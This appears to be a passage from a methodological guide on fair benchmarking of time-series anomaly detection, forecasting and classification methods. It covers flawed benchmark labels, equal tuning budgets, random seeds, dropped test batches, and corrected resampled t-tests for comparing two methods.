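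Wu and Keogh found other faults in the benchmarks that raise the scores of trivial methods or lower those of good ones. Many anomalies come near the end of the recording, because the machine broke soon after, so a method that always flags the last point is often right. In a series of New York taxi demand, the five labelled anomalies include Thanksgiving and a blizzard, but not Independence Day, Labor Day or the street protests after the Eric Garner grand jury decision. A detector that found those events would lose points for each one. The anomaly labelled as the marathon was really caused by the clocks changing that day.

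Their replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, has 250 series with exactly one anomaly each. A detector picks the most likely location in each series and is scored right or wrong. To get reliable labels, they used evidence from outside the series. For example, they labeled a subtle irregularity in a pulse recording using an abnormal heartbeat in a simultaneous electrocardiogram. In a recording of a limping man's right-foot steps, they replaced one with a step from his left foot. This design makes scoring simple, but it assumes the user knows there is exactly one anomaly, which is rarely true of a real sensor.

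### Principal components against deep detectors

Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested simple detectors on the usual multi-sensor datasets. Their most successful baseline uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the readings vary most. For a plant with 51 sensors, they keep the first 30 directions found in normal training data. They then rebuild the 51 readings at each new time step from those directions alone and use the largest error on any sensor as the anomaly score. When the plant runs normally, its sensors vary together in familiar ways, so the rebuilt readings are close to the real ones. If a tank fills while its inlet valve reads closed, the combination is new and the error jumps.

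The method scores each time step on its own. Like the mean and standard deviation in classification, its scores would not change if the time steps were shuffled. Sarfraz and colleagues compared it with six deep detectors using plain F1 and a range-based F1, which measures how much of each anomalous interval a detector covers and penalises splitting one anomaly into many alarms.

| Dataset | Best deep detector, F1 | Principal components, F1 | Best deep detector, range F1 | Principal components, range F1 |
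|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.810 | **0.833** | 0.425 | **0.574** |
| WADI, all 127 sensors | 0.347 | **0.501** | 0.434 | **0.557** |
| WADI, 112 sensors | 0.571 | **0.655** | 0.609 | **0.699** |
| SMD | 0.526 | **0.572** | 0.570 | **0.580** |

The baseline wins throughout the table, but some of its leads are more reliable than others. Researchers usually rescale each sensor's errors before applying the threshold, and the table uses whichever rescaling gave each method its best test score. On SWaT, the winner depends on the rescaling. When the errors are rescaled by the median and interquartile range, a common choice, GDN scores 0.810 and principal components 0.756. GDN also has a larger area under the precision-recall curve on SWaT, a measure that needs no threshold, at 0.762 against 0.744 for principal components. Sarfraz and colleagues repeat Keogh's warning that SWaT is too flawed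 to use. On the 112-sensor WADI data, principal components score higher than GDN under every rescaling.

In the two WADI rows, GDN's score rises from 0.347 to 0.571 when 15 sensors are left out, and some papers drop sensors without saying which.

Sarfraz and colleagues then asked what the deep detectors had learned. They trained a linear model to copy each network's outputs and used the copy as a detector. On SWaT, GDN scored 0.810 and its linear copy 0.808, while TranAD, a transformer, scored 0.799 and its copy 0.800. On WADI, the copy of GDN was slightly worse than the original and the copy of TranAD clearly better. The networks may well compute something non-linear, but on these datasets it doesn't help them find anomalies. The methods also tended to find and miss the same anomalies. Sarfraz and colleagues concluded that the anomalies in these datasets are mostly either too easy or too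 hard to detect, with few in between that could separate a good detector from a mediocre one.

For a single series, they turned each step into a short vector of the current value and the four before it, then applied the same method, principal components. On four blood-pressure recordings, it clearly beat MERLIN, a specialised search for unusual subsequences, on two, lost narrowly on one, and lost by more on the other. Four series are too few to rank the methods.

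### Newer measures and TSB-AD

Researchers have since proposed several scores to replace point adjustment. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them with random detectors on six benchmarks. None of the replacements failed against a single random run. The random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the series, and on at most 2% for scores that use the precision-recall curve.

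The results changed when Lyu kept the best of several random runs, as a careless researcher might do with random seeds. Under affiliation F1, a popular score, the random detector then came that close on a quarter of the series after only three attempts. Under scores that use the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, it took about ten. Results under precision-recall scores and Kim and colleagues' adjusted rule barely changed, except on one benchmark after many attempts.

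Another remedy is to subtract what chance would earn. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows a correction from the study of clustering:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{V - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\max} - V_{\text{random}}},$$

where $V$ is the detector's score, $V_{\text{random}}$ the expected score of a random detector and $V_{\max}$ the score of a perfect one. This is the skill score from forecasting with a random detector as the baseline. Applied to the plain F1 scores above, it turns GDN's 0.810 on SWaT into 0.76 and its 0.217 on MSL into 0.03.

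TSB-AD, published in 2024, is the largest attempt to fix data, scores and tuning together. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos started from public datasets, removed series with the faults that Wu and Keogh had described, and had four people check the labels with the help of detection algorithms. This left 1,070 series, 870 of them with one variable, from 40 datasets. The benchmark reserves a separate set of series for tuning, so nobody needs to choose settings on the data used for the ranking. Liu and Paparrizos recommend a score called VUS-PR, which takes the area under the precision-recall curve and gives partial credit for alarms just outside the labelled anomaly, without using point adjustment.

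Liu and Paparrizos ran 40 detectors: 25 statistical methods, 10 neural networks and 5 pretrained models. Simpler architectures and statistical methods often did better than the more advanced networks. Neural networks looked promising on series with many variables, and pretrained models on single-point anomalies. The result for neural networks qualifies the finding of Sarfraz and colleagues, whose principal-component method beat the networks on multi-sensor data, which also has many variables. TSB-AD has far more datasets and tunes every method, so its results should carry more weight.

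TSB-AD may also be biased. To get more single-variable series, Liu and Paparrizos split up multi-sensor recordings and kept the channels on which at least one existing detector scored well (the top 40% by each measure). This removes channels whose labels make no sense, but also anomalies that no current method can find. Liu and Paparrizos also disagree with Wu and Keogh about easy problems. They argue that a series should not be thrown out just because its anomaly is trivial, since it is useful to know when a sophisticated detector fails on one.

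Recent papers have started to adopt these rules. The paper introducing *PaAno* (2026), a detector that learns from short patches of a series, drops point adjustment and reports four threshold-free scores, and *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) also uses the fixed tuning and evaluation lists of TSB-AD. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) reports that TAB, another recent benchmark, includes 44 methods and that surveys of the field agree no single detector is best everywhere. For a multi-sensor system, the principal-component error is a sensible baseline that takes minutes to set up. For a single series, a one-line threshold on the change between neighbouring values quickly shows whether the anomalies are too easy to justify a neural network.

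## Giving every method the same conditions

If two teams keep different sensors from the WADI water-plant data, you can't tell from their scores which detector is better. A comparison is fair when the methods differ only in the part the claim is about.

The conditions that have to match depend on the claim. Showing that attention between series improves forecasts requires two models that are identical apart from that attention. If the claim is that one forecasting program is more accurate than another, each program can keep its own design, but both need the same data, comparable tuning, and the same test.

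Many papers compare whole programs and then credit the result to one component. *TimeRecipe* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasting networks by five design choices: whether the model normalizes each input window, whether it separates trend from season, how it encodes the input, what kind of layer it uses, and whether it combines information across time or across series. By its classification, DLinear and PatchTST differ in four of the five, so a performance gap between them can't be credited to attention alone.

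### Input variables and preprocessing

Calendar inputs give a model the date and time of each step, often as sine and cosine waves. The original iTransformer code uses them, but the original PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer (a transformer with attention both over time and between series) don't. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) ran each model with and without calendar inputs and kept everything else fixed. Their main results, used below unless otherwise stated, are MSEs at a horizon of 96 steps, averaged over three random seeds.

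Adding calendar inputs alone cut PatchTST's error on the road-traffic data from 0.383 to 0.355. On the Solar data, which cover 137 power plants at ten-minute intervals, it cut DLinear's error from 0.285 to 0.246 and PatchTST's from 0.225 to 0.196. The models received only 96 past values on that dataset, or 16 hours, so their input didn't include the same time on the previous day. Crossformer's error barely changed on any dataset, and DLinear's rose slightly on the Weather data.

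These shifts can make one model appear better than another. In the original code, only iTransformer receives the calendar, and its error on Solar is 12% lower than PatchTST's (0.197 versus 0.225). Nearly all of that gap comes from the calendar. The errors of iTransformer and PatchTST are 0.221 and 0.225 when neither has it, and 0.197 and 0.196 when both do.

To compare methods fairly, it is better to offer them all the same information and use validation data to decide whether each one uses it than to force the same inputs on all of them. For example, calendar inputs lowered Chronos-2's error on ETTh1 from 0.378 to 0.370 when it had 720 past values, but raised its error on ETTm1 from 0.919 to 5.667 when it had 96.

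Preprocessing can also give some methods a hidden advantage. ARIMA takes differences as part of the method, and PatchTST rescales each input window by its own mean and spread, then reverses the step on its output. A plain regression does neither unless someone adds it. Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, tested 11 models on about 29,000 series from the M4 competition with 16 combinations of differencing, scaling and a transformation that evens out the variance. Linear regression had a MASE of 2.87 on raw data, against 2.22 for Theta, but improved to 2.27 on differenced data. Boosted trees improved from 2.75 to 2.16 with differencing and scaling, better than Theta's score with any combination.

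Padilha and colleagues also report gains of 27% to 87% from choosing the preprocessing separately for each series, but those figures need more caution because they picked the best of the 16 combinations for each series by its test error, which a forecaster could not know in advance. Even if all 16 were equally good, the lowest of 16 noisy errors would be well below the average, and models with erratic forecasts would gain the most. This kind of luck has much less effect on the results that use one combination for all series.

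### The look-back window

Giving every method the same window would remove the mismatch between the autoregression and the networks in the earlier comparison, but the result could still depend on the window's length, because methods differ in how much they gain from a longer history. In the experiments of Moretti and colleagues, going from 96 to 336 past hours cut DLinear's error on Traffic from 0.609 to 0.407 and iTransformer's only from 0.393 to 0.363, so iTransformer's lead shrank from 35% to 11%. They tuned DLinear only for the longer window, but that can't explain much of the change, since an exact linear regression did no better than untuned DLinear at 96 steps.

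In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues used validation data to select a window of 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 past steps for each model. They selected 96 steps in only 11% of cases for models that forecast each series from its own past, and 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases for models that combine series. On the Weather data, Crossformer clearly beat TimeMixer at 96 steps but lost to it at 336.

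With tuned windows, PatchTST had the best average rank of ten model versions on the seven standard datasets (2.14), and DLinear almost matched it on ETTh1 (0.423 against 0.422). But on six simulated chaotic systems whose variables affect one another, such as a double pendulum, DLinear came last on five, and model versions that combine series beat versions that don't in 18 of 24 comparisons.

The worst practice is to tune the window for the new method only. Abdelmalak and colleagues give the example of IRPA, whose developers tried windows of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps for their own method but left every baseline at 96.

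### Shared parameters or separate ones

A model can be global, local, or a hybrid that shares most parameters across series but gives each series a few of its own. According to Moretti and colleagues, papers often don't mention this choice, and readers can find it only in the code. TimeMixer, for example, has separate parameters for each series in its normalization step.

In their experiments on Electricity, the original TimeMixer (a hybrid) has a slightly lower error than the original iTransformer (a global model), 0.151 against 0.154. But iTransformer has the lower error when both are global (0.154 against 0.180) and when both are hybrids (0.139 against 0.151). TimeMixer ranks first in the original setup because a hybrid is being compared with a global model.

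Separate parameters don't always help. They raised iTransformer's error on Traffic from 0.409 to 0.435, perhaps because the 862 road sensors all measure the same thing and a shared model can learn from all of them. A model with separate parameters for each series also can't forecast a new series until someone fits parameters for it. If the claim is about new products or newly installed sensors, only methods that can forecast an unseen series belong in the comparison.

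### Results with equal inputs and tuning

Moretti and colleagues then gave the models the same calendar inputs, tuned them, and used 336 past steps on all datasets except Solar, where they kept 96. They also built deliberately simple networks, including a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers.

| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared weights | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.410 | 0.222 |
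| Linear, separate weights per series | 0.134 | **0.144** | 0.426 | 0.223 |
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.407 | 0.246 |
| Plain MLP | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.376 | **0.194** |
| TimeMixer | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.373 | 0.199 |
| PatchTST | **0.125** | 0.148 | **0.345** | 0.197 |

PatchTST beats the shared linear model by 11% on Electricity and 16% on Traffic, so deep networks have a real advantage on these large datasets. The size of that advantage depends on the baseline. Against the linear model with separate weights, PatchTST's lead on Electricity is 7%, and at a horizon of 720 steps it is 2%.

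The best model on Weather is a linear regression fitted separately to each of the dataset's 21 series. The series are different physical measurements, so there is less reason to share weights between them. The regression also has the lowest MSE at the three longer horizons. However, PatchTST has a lower MAE at 96 steps, 0.195 against the regression's 0.209.

The plain MLP is about as accurate as TimeMixer everywhere, which suggests that TimeMixer's special structure adds little when the models get the same inputs. Moretti and colleagues tuned the models equally but narrowly. They call the tuning extensive, but their appendix lists only the width of the hidden layers, which they chose for the 96-step horizon and reused for the longer ones.

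They also tested iTransformer's main idea, attention between series, by replacing it with an ordinary feedforward layer. The resulting model forecasts each series from its own past. With 96 past steps, the error went from 0.148 to 0.149 on Electricity, stayed at 0.171 on Weather, and fell from 0.393 to 0.390 on Traffic and from 0.208 to 0.194 on Solar. With 720 past steps, attention lowered the error in 5 of 16 combinations of dataset and horizon, including Electricity at 720 steps ahead (0.195 with attention, 0.201 without). Attention may help more with a longer history, but its contribution on these four datasets is small.

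### Copied results and model cards

Researchers often save computing time by copying the baselines' error scores from earlier papers. These scores depend on the window, inputs and tuning used in those papers, which the new paper's table rarely shows. Moretti and colleagues advise against mixing copied and new results unless the two setups are identical, for example because a third party ran both.

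Even careful researchers sometimes copy results from other papers. When some of their TimeMixer runs on Electricity and Traffic ran out of memory, Abdelmalak and colleagues filled the gaps with tuned results from the TimeMixer paper and marked them with asterisks. Readers can see which results were copied, but those results come from a different tuning procedure than the rest of the table.

To make the hidden choices visible, Moretti and colleagues propose a forecasting model card, a short form that a model's developers fill in. Developers record the window length, whether the model can forecast unseen series, how it treats missing values, which parameters the series share, and what scaling and extra inputs it uses. They also describe how the model processes time and relations between series, and how its computational requirements grow with the length and number of series. The example card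 for PatchTST lists a window of 336, shared parameters and no calendar inputs, so a reader can tell that PatchTST should not be compared directly with iTransformer. The card has no fields for the number of tuning trials, the random seeds or the ensemble size, so a paper has to report those separately.

### What an equal tuning budget means

Suppose one method has two settings with five options each, and another has fifty on-off switches. The first has 25 configurations and the second has $2^{50}$, about a thousand trillion. Each of the three common ways to give them an equal chance favors a different kind of method.

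One is to give every method the same number of trials. If a researcher tries $n$ configurations at random, the chance that at least one of them is among the best share $q$ of all configurations is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With 20 random trials, the chance of finding a configuration in the top 5% is 64%, and with 60 trials it is 95%. These chances are the same for both methods, but the top 5% of 25 configurations is only the best one, while the top 5% of $2^{50}$ includes about 56 trillion, many of which may be far from the best. Giving each method the same number of trials therefore favors methods with few settings. It also lets a slow network use far more computing time than a fast baseline.

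Abdelmalak and colleagues gave every model 20 trials per dataset and horizon, with software that used the earlier trials to choose the next. The search covered the window, two layer widths, learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$, 1 to 10 layers, and dropout (the share of a network's units switched off at random during training) from 0 to 0.9. On Electricity, iTransformer's average error was 0.220, against 0.162 for DLinear. Moretti and colleagues got 0.178 for iTransformer over the same four horizons with a fixed window of 96 steps, which was one of the options in that search. With 336 steps they got 0.166, level with their DLinear. Their iTransformer also had extra parameters for each series, which probably explains some of the difference, but 20 trials over such wide ranges may also have missed the good settings. Using each method's published settings as its first trial would reduce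 this risk and take little computation.

Another option is to give every method the same computing time. This favors fast methods, since a researcher can test thousands of configurations of a linear regression in the time it takes to train a few configurations of a large network. If the validation period is short, some of those thousands will also look good by luck. This approach makes most sense for someone who has a fixed amount of computing time and wants to know which method to use it on.

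The last option is to run each method the way its developers recommend, which suits anyone who wants to check a published claim. This favors well-known methods whose recipes researchers have refined for years, often on the same datasets used in the test. Simple baselines are often at a disadvantage because few people write recipes for them, so they run with software defaults, like the automatic ARIMA limited to about five past values.

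When comparing a new network with a simple baseline, a good default is to give both the same number of tuning trials, with the published settings among them, because readers can easily check this. In *TempusBench*, Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2025) use one procedure for every method that has settings to tune: they try the candidates on validation data and keep the one with the lowest average MSE. By their count, six earlier benchmarks, including GIFT-Eval, had no such automatic tuning. Pretrained models need no search at this stage because their developers did it before release, so giving ARIMA 20 trials and Chronos-2 none doesn't by itself favour ARIMA.

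### Ensembles and random seeds

N-BEATS, a network made of stacked fully connected layers, became known for its accuracy on M4. The results in *N-BEATS* (2019) come from the median forecast of 180 networks that differ in training loss, window length and random starting weights. The developers used an ensemble because all the top M4 entries did.

Some later work uses the name N-BEATS for a single network. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) trains one N-BEATS model on the monthly M4 series with a 48-month window. That is reasonable because the study uses N-BEATS as an example of a flexible model and doesn't try to rank methods. But it also describes N-BEATS as competitive with the leading neural methods on M4, a result that came from the ensemble.

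Whether a single member is a fair stand-in depends on the claim. Averaging improves almost any network. If each member's error has a mean square of $v$ and any two members' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ members has a mean squared error of

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, an ensemble of ten has 18% less error than a single member. A new ensemble that beats a single N-BEATS network by 18% may therefore have no better design. To support a claim about the design, the researcher should compare single networks with single networks, or ensembles of the same size. To support a claim that the new method is more accurate than N-BEATS, the researcher has to compare it with the N-BEATS ensemble. That ensemble may not need all 180 networks, since *Neural forecasting at scale* (2021) found that three or four rounds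 of bagging (training further copies on varied samples and combining them) were enough for an accurate ensemble.

A neural network's error changes with the random seed that sets its starting weights, while an exact linear regression gives the same answer every time. The size of the change depends on the model. In *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024), repeated runs of NLinear on the Weather data differed by at most 0.003, on an error of about 0.22. In one experiment by Moretti and colleagues, Crossformer's error on Solar had a mean of 0.177 and a standard deviation of 0.008. The best of five runs is on average about 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, so reporting only the best of five Crossformer runs would improve its score by about 5%. Every method with random starting weights needs the same number of seeds, and the table should give the mean and the spread.

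### Test windows

Even the test set can differ between methods without anyone noticing. Programs usually score the test windows in batches, and some common code discards the last batch if it is incomplete. *TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on ETTh2, where 2,880 test steps and a horizon of 336 give 2,545 test windows. A batch size of 32 leaves out the last 17 windows, and a batch size of 512 leaves out the last 497, about a fifth of the test.

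| Batch size | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing dropped) | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | **0.4120** |
| 32 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | **0.4084** |
| 128 | **0.3750** | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 512 | **0.3483** | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

FEDformer beats PatchTST on the full test, but PatchTST wins when the batches are large and the incomplete last batch is dropped. If the trained model was the same in every row, PatchTST's average error on the 497 missing windows was about 0.72, twice its error on the rest, because the last part of the test period was harder. Comparing PatchTST at a batch size of 512 with FEDformer at 32 would give PatchTST a false 15% lead. Keeping the incomplete batch, as *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* does, avoids this problem.

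Some methods also can't forecast every series. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested 25 methods on the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers. They used the same rolling origins for every method and retrained the models that learn across customers at each origin. Four methods needed more history than some customers had, so they covered only 10,341 of the 11,516 test cases. The four include DeepAR and N-HiTS, the two networks at the top of the accuracy table. On the cases that every method completed, IMAPA, a classical method for irregular demand, has the best average rank, but its lead is too small for the order to mean much. When methods have gaps, researchers should compare them on the shared cases or fill the gaps with an agreed fallback, such as the seasonal naive forecast.

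A comparison should also score the series that the claim is about. Islam and Mohammed's company uses a seasonal naive forecast adjusted for recent momentum, which placed second of 19 methods for total spending across the market but 23rd of 25 for individual customers. The ups and downs of individual customers largely cancel out in the total, leaving a smooth series that most methods can forecast. The ranking for the total therefore doesn't help someone who needs forecasts for each customer.

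### When to report cost

Computing time matters most when methods have similar errors. On Electricity, TimeMixer and the plain MLP both have an error of 0.129, but Moretti and colleagues found that TimeMixer used about 20 times as much graphics-processor time. PatchTST was 3% more accurate than the MLP and used 3.7 times as much. Whether that gain justifies the extra computing time depends on how many forecasts a user needs and how much an error matters.

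The comparison also depends on how training time is measured. PatchTST took 1.8 times as much elapsed time as DLinear to train on a batch, but 7 times as much processor time, because data loading and other overhead took up much of the elapsed time. It is best to report both times and memory use, all measured on one machine.

Researchers should always report how much computation each method uses when they claim that a method is practical, when methods receive different amounts of tuning, or when they leave a method out because it is too slow. Islam and Mohammed handled such an omission well. They left one Chronos model out of a twelve-month check because it took about fifty times as long per series as the other pretrained models, and they reported that it had ranked 20th of 25 in the main test. Computation matters less for a narrow scientific question, such as whether attention between series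 carries any useful information.

### A protocol

1. Write the claim in one sentence. If it is about a component, build a second version of the new model with that component replaced by a plain layer, and keep everything else identical.
2. Choose the series, forecast horizons and rolling origins before running anything, and keep the test period out of every decision. For pretrained models, check their training data for overlap with the test.
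3. Include the seasonal naive forecast, the last-value forecast, a linear model with shared weights, a linear model with separate weights per series, and the strongest published rival.
4. Offer every method the same input variables and preprocessing steps, and let the validation data decide which ones it uses.
5. Give every method the same number of tuning trials, with the look-back window among the settings and the published settings as the first trial. Tune separately for each horizon.
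6. Run the final settings with at least five seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. Match the ensemble sizes if the claim is about a model's design.
7. Score every test window, including the last incomplete batch. If a method can't forecast some series, use an agreed fallback and report how often.
8. Run the baselines yourself. First reproduce each baseline's published result under its original conditions, to make sure that the code works.
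9. Report the number of trials, the total tuning time, and the time and memory for training and forecasting, with a model card for each method.
10. Save the error of every method on every test window, because a test of whether a difference is larger than chance needs these individual errors.

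## Testing a difference between two methods on one dataset

Even when two methods are tested under identical conditions, one will almost always have a lower error. Before calling that method better, a researcher needs to know whether the gap would reappear with other data.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, lists four reasons why a measured difference between two methods varies. A method may happen to suit the test examples or the training examples. A neural network's results change between training runs because it starts from random weights. Wrong labels in the test data add errors that no method can avoid.

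Which sources of variation matter depends on the claim. Dietterich gives the example of a company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells. It trains one classifier and builds it into the product, so it needs to know how accurate that classifier is. Another company sells an email program that learns to filter each user's junk mail, so it needs a learning algorithm that works well on new training data. Papers that introduce a time-series classifier usually make a claim like the email company's, that the method will work when other people train it on their own data. To support it, researchers have to vary the training data as well as the test data.

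### The same resamples for both methods

On a small classification dataset, researchers can vary both the training and test sets by redrawing the split between them, often 30 times. Each resample gives one accuracy for the new method and one for the baseline. A harder resample, for instance one where few training series resemble the test series, usually lowers both accuracies.

Suppose that each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across resamples, and that the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.92. The variance of their difference is then

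$$25 + 25 - 2(0.92)(25) = 4,$$

so the difference has a standard deviation of only 2 points. If each method had its own set of random splits, the correlation would be close to zero and the standard deviation would be about 7. Using the same resamples costs nothing and makes a gap of 1 point much easier to detect. Large, Lines and Bagnall (2017), in *The Heterogeneous Ensembles of Standard Classification Algorithms (HESCA)*, always compare classifiers in this way, as Henderson and colleagues did in the schizophrenia study.

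Pairing the two methods' results helps only if the analysis uses the differences between them. Reporting two averages with separate error bars of 5 points loses this benefit, because the bars overlap heavily even when the new method does better on nearly every resample.

### Why the ordinary t-test finds too many differences

Let $d_j$ be the new method's accuracy minus the baseline's on resample $j$, and let $\bar d$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ differences. The ordinary paired t-test divides the mean by its standard error:

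$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 30 resamples, a mean gain of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2, $t$ is 2.74. If the methods were equally accurate and the differences independent, $t$ would be at least this far from zero about 1% of the time. Most papers would report the gain as significant.

The differences are not independent, though. If a dataset has 100 series and each resample trains on 90 of them, any two training sets share 81 series on average. The test sets overlap too. An unusual series that suits the new method helps it in every resample that tests on that series, and the t-test counts each occurrence as new evidence.

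The error grows with the number of resamples, so running enough of them could make almost any small gap significant. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same over 1,000 resamples, $t$ would rise to 15.8, although the dataset would still have only 100 series.

Dietterich tested how often this happens by simulating pairs of algorithms with equal accuracy. The t-test on random splits found a difference so often that he dropped it from his later experiments and concluded that researchers should never use it. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Large and colleagues apply to paired resamples, uses the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes. It also requires independent differences, so switching to it does not solve the problem.

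### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, kept the t-test but enlarged its variance. Their argument starts with the variance of an average of correlated numbers. If each difference has variance $v$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

This is the same formula as for the error of an ensemble. As $n$ grows, the variance falls towards $v\rho$, whereas the ordinary t-test wrongly assumes that it falls to zero.

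Correlation causes another error. Correlated differences lie closer together than independent ones would, so their sample variance $s^2$ is too small. On average it equals $v(1-\rho)$. Dividing the true variance of the mean by this amount gives

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\bar d)}{E[s^2]} = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The ordinary test uses only the $1/n$.

To use the formula, one needs $\rho$, which the resamples themselves can't supply reliably. Nadeau and Bengio replaced it with an approximation. They supposed that a method's error on a test example depends on that example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. Two resamples are then correlated only because their test sets share examples. With $n_1$ training and $n_2$ test examples, two random test sets share a fraction $n_2/(n_1+n_2)$ of their examples on average, and this fraction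 is also the correlation. Substituting it makes $\rho/(1-\rho)$ equal to $n_2/n_1$, so the corrected statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)s^2}},$$

which one compares with a t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

The example with 30 resamples, a mean gain of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2 now looks quite different:

| Test | $t$ | p-value | 95% interval for the gain | Smallest significant gain |
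|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.74 | 0.01 | 0.25 to 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Corrected, test set a ninth of the training set | 1.32 | 0.20 | −0.55 to 2.55 | 1.55 |
| Corrected, test and training sets equal | 0.49 | 0.63 | −3.16 to 5.16 | 4.16 |

The standard deviation is 2 throughout the table to isolate the effect of the correction. In practice, a larger test set would usually make the differences less variable, which would offset part of the loss in the bottom row.

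More resamples barely help. With the 90/10 split and 1,000 resamples, the corrected $t$ is 1.49, and it can never exceed 1.5 however many we use. Resampling averages out the luck of the split but adds no new series, so under the approximation, the variance that remains after unlimited resampling equals the variance from testing once on every series in the dataset.

In an earlier conference version of the paper, Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction by simulation. They drew 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset of 20,000, repeated this 500 times, and compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier that they had weakened until it was about as accurate as the tree. They set the tests to a false-alarm rate of 10%. The ordinary test on resamples raised false alarms far more often than that. With 90% of the data used for training, the corrected test's rate was usually close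 to 10% or slightly below. Using more than 15 resamples added little power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference.

### Which variance goes into the formula

The $s^2$ in the corrected test is the variance of the paired differences. Henderson and Fulcher instead define it as the variance of "all resampled classification accuracy values". Taken literally, that would undo the benefit of using the same resamples for both methods. In the example above, each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points, and using 5 instead of the differences' standard deviation of 2 would lower the corrected $t$ from 1.32 to 0.53.

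Their results are probably unaffected, because they ran the test with Henderson's R package correctR. *Introduction to correctR* (Henderson, 2025) describes the quantity as the variance from the standard paired t-test, and the package's function *resampled_ttest* subtracts one set of scores from the other before computing the variance. This is strong evidence but not proof, because the code available now is from a later version than the one they cite. Anyone who writes the test from the formula in the paper should use the variance of the differences.

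### When the correction is too strict

The approximation works best when the training set is much larger than the test set, but in the UCR archive the test set is often much larger. In FreezerSmallTrain, 99% of the series are in the test set, so $n_2/n_1$ is 99. With 30 resamples and a standard deviation of 2 points, a method would have to win by about 41 points to reach significance. On FordB, where 82% of the series are in the training set, it would need about 2 points with the same number of resamples and standard deviation.

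The formula gives a nonsensical threshold of 41 points because it assumes that the choice of training examples doesn't matter. When the training set holds only 1% of the series, that choice probably matters more than anything else. Two random training sets of that size share almost no series, so the differences are much less correlated than the formula implies. Some of the many ties that Henderson and Fulcher report between feature libraries may therefore come from the test's lack of power.

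A dataset like FreezerSmallTrain allows a better design, with 30 non-overlapping training sets and about 70% of the series left for a single test set. Dietterich describes this design for large datasets, with an analysis of variance that separates the effects of the algorithm, the training set and the individual test example.

### Cross-validation and methods that are slow to train

Ten-fold cross-validation divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn, after training on the other nine. The test sets never overlap, but any two training sets share eight of their nine parts. Dietterich found that an ordinary t-test on the ten differences between the two methods detected nonexistent differences somewhat too often, though it was also the most likely of the five tests he compared to detect a real one.

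Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data. In practice, researchers use $1/k$ as the correlation between folds. For ten folds, this adds 1/9 to the $1/n$ term, the same correction as for a 90/10 resample.

If a network takes days to train, 30 resamples may be out of reach. Dietterich recommends McNemar's test for methods that can run only once. It uses only the test examples on which the methods disagree. Let $n_{01}$ be the number that only the new method gets wrong and $n_{10}$ the number that only the baseline gets wrong. The statistic is

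$$\frac{(|n_{01}-n_{10}|-1)^2}{n_{01}+n_{10}},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a test set has 100 series, the new method alone gets 4 wrong, and the baseline alone gets 10 wrong. The new method is 6 points more accurate, but the statistic is 25/14, or 1.79, so the gap could easily be chance.

McNemar's test compares two classifiers that are already trained, so it can't measure how the result would change with another training set or other starting weights. Dietterich advises using it only when those effects are small. For methods that can run ten times, he proposed a test based on five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation. The two training sets in each repetition share no examples. He found this test slightly more powerful than McNemar's, but Nadeau and Bengio found it less powerful than their corrected test, even after they discarded 40% of the data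 to make the comparison fair.

### Absence of a significant difference

The correction reduces false positives but also reduces the test's power. In a simulated example from Henderson's guide, one model has an average accuracy of about 60% and the other about 40%, over 30 resamples with 80 training and 20 test examples. The scores vary so much that even this 20-point gap gives a corrected $t$ of only 2.41, with a p-value of 0.02. The ordinary test would give a $t$ of about 7.

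A p-value of 0.20 is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good. In the worked example, the 95% interval runs from −0.55 to 2.55 points, so the data are compatible with the baseline being about half a point better and with the new method being about two and a half points better. People often misread such results in favor of simple baselines. If a paper reports no significant difference between ROCKET and a two-number classifier on a dataset of 40 series, the dataset may just be too small to detect one.

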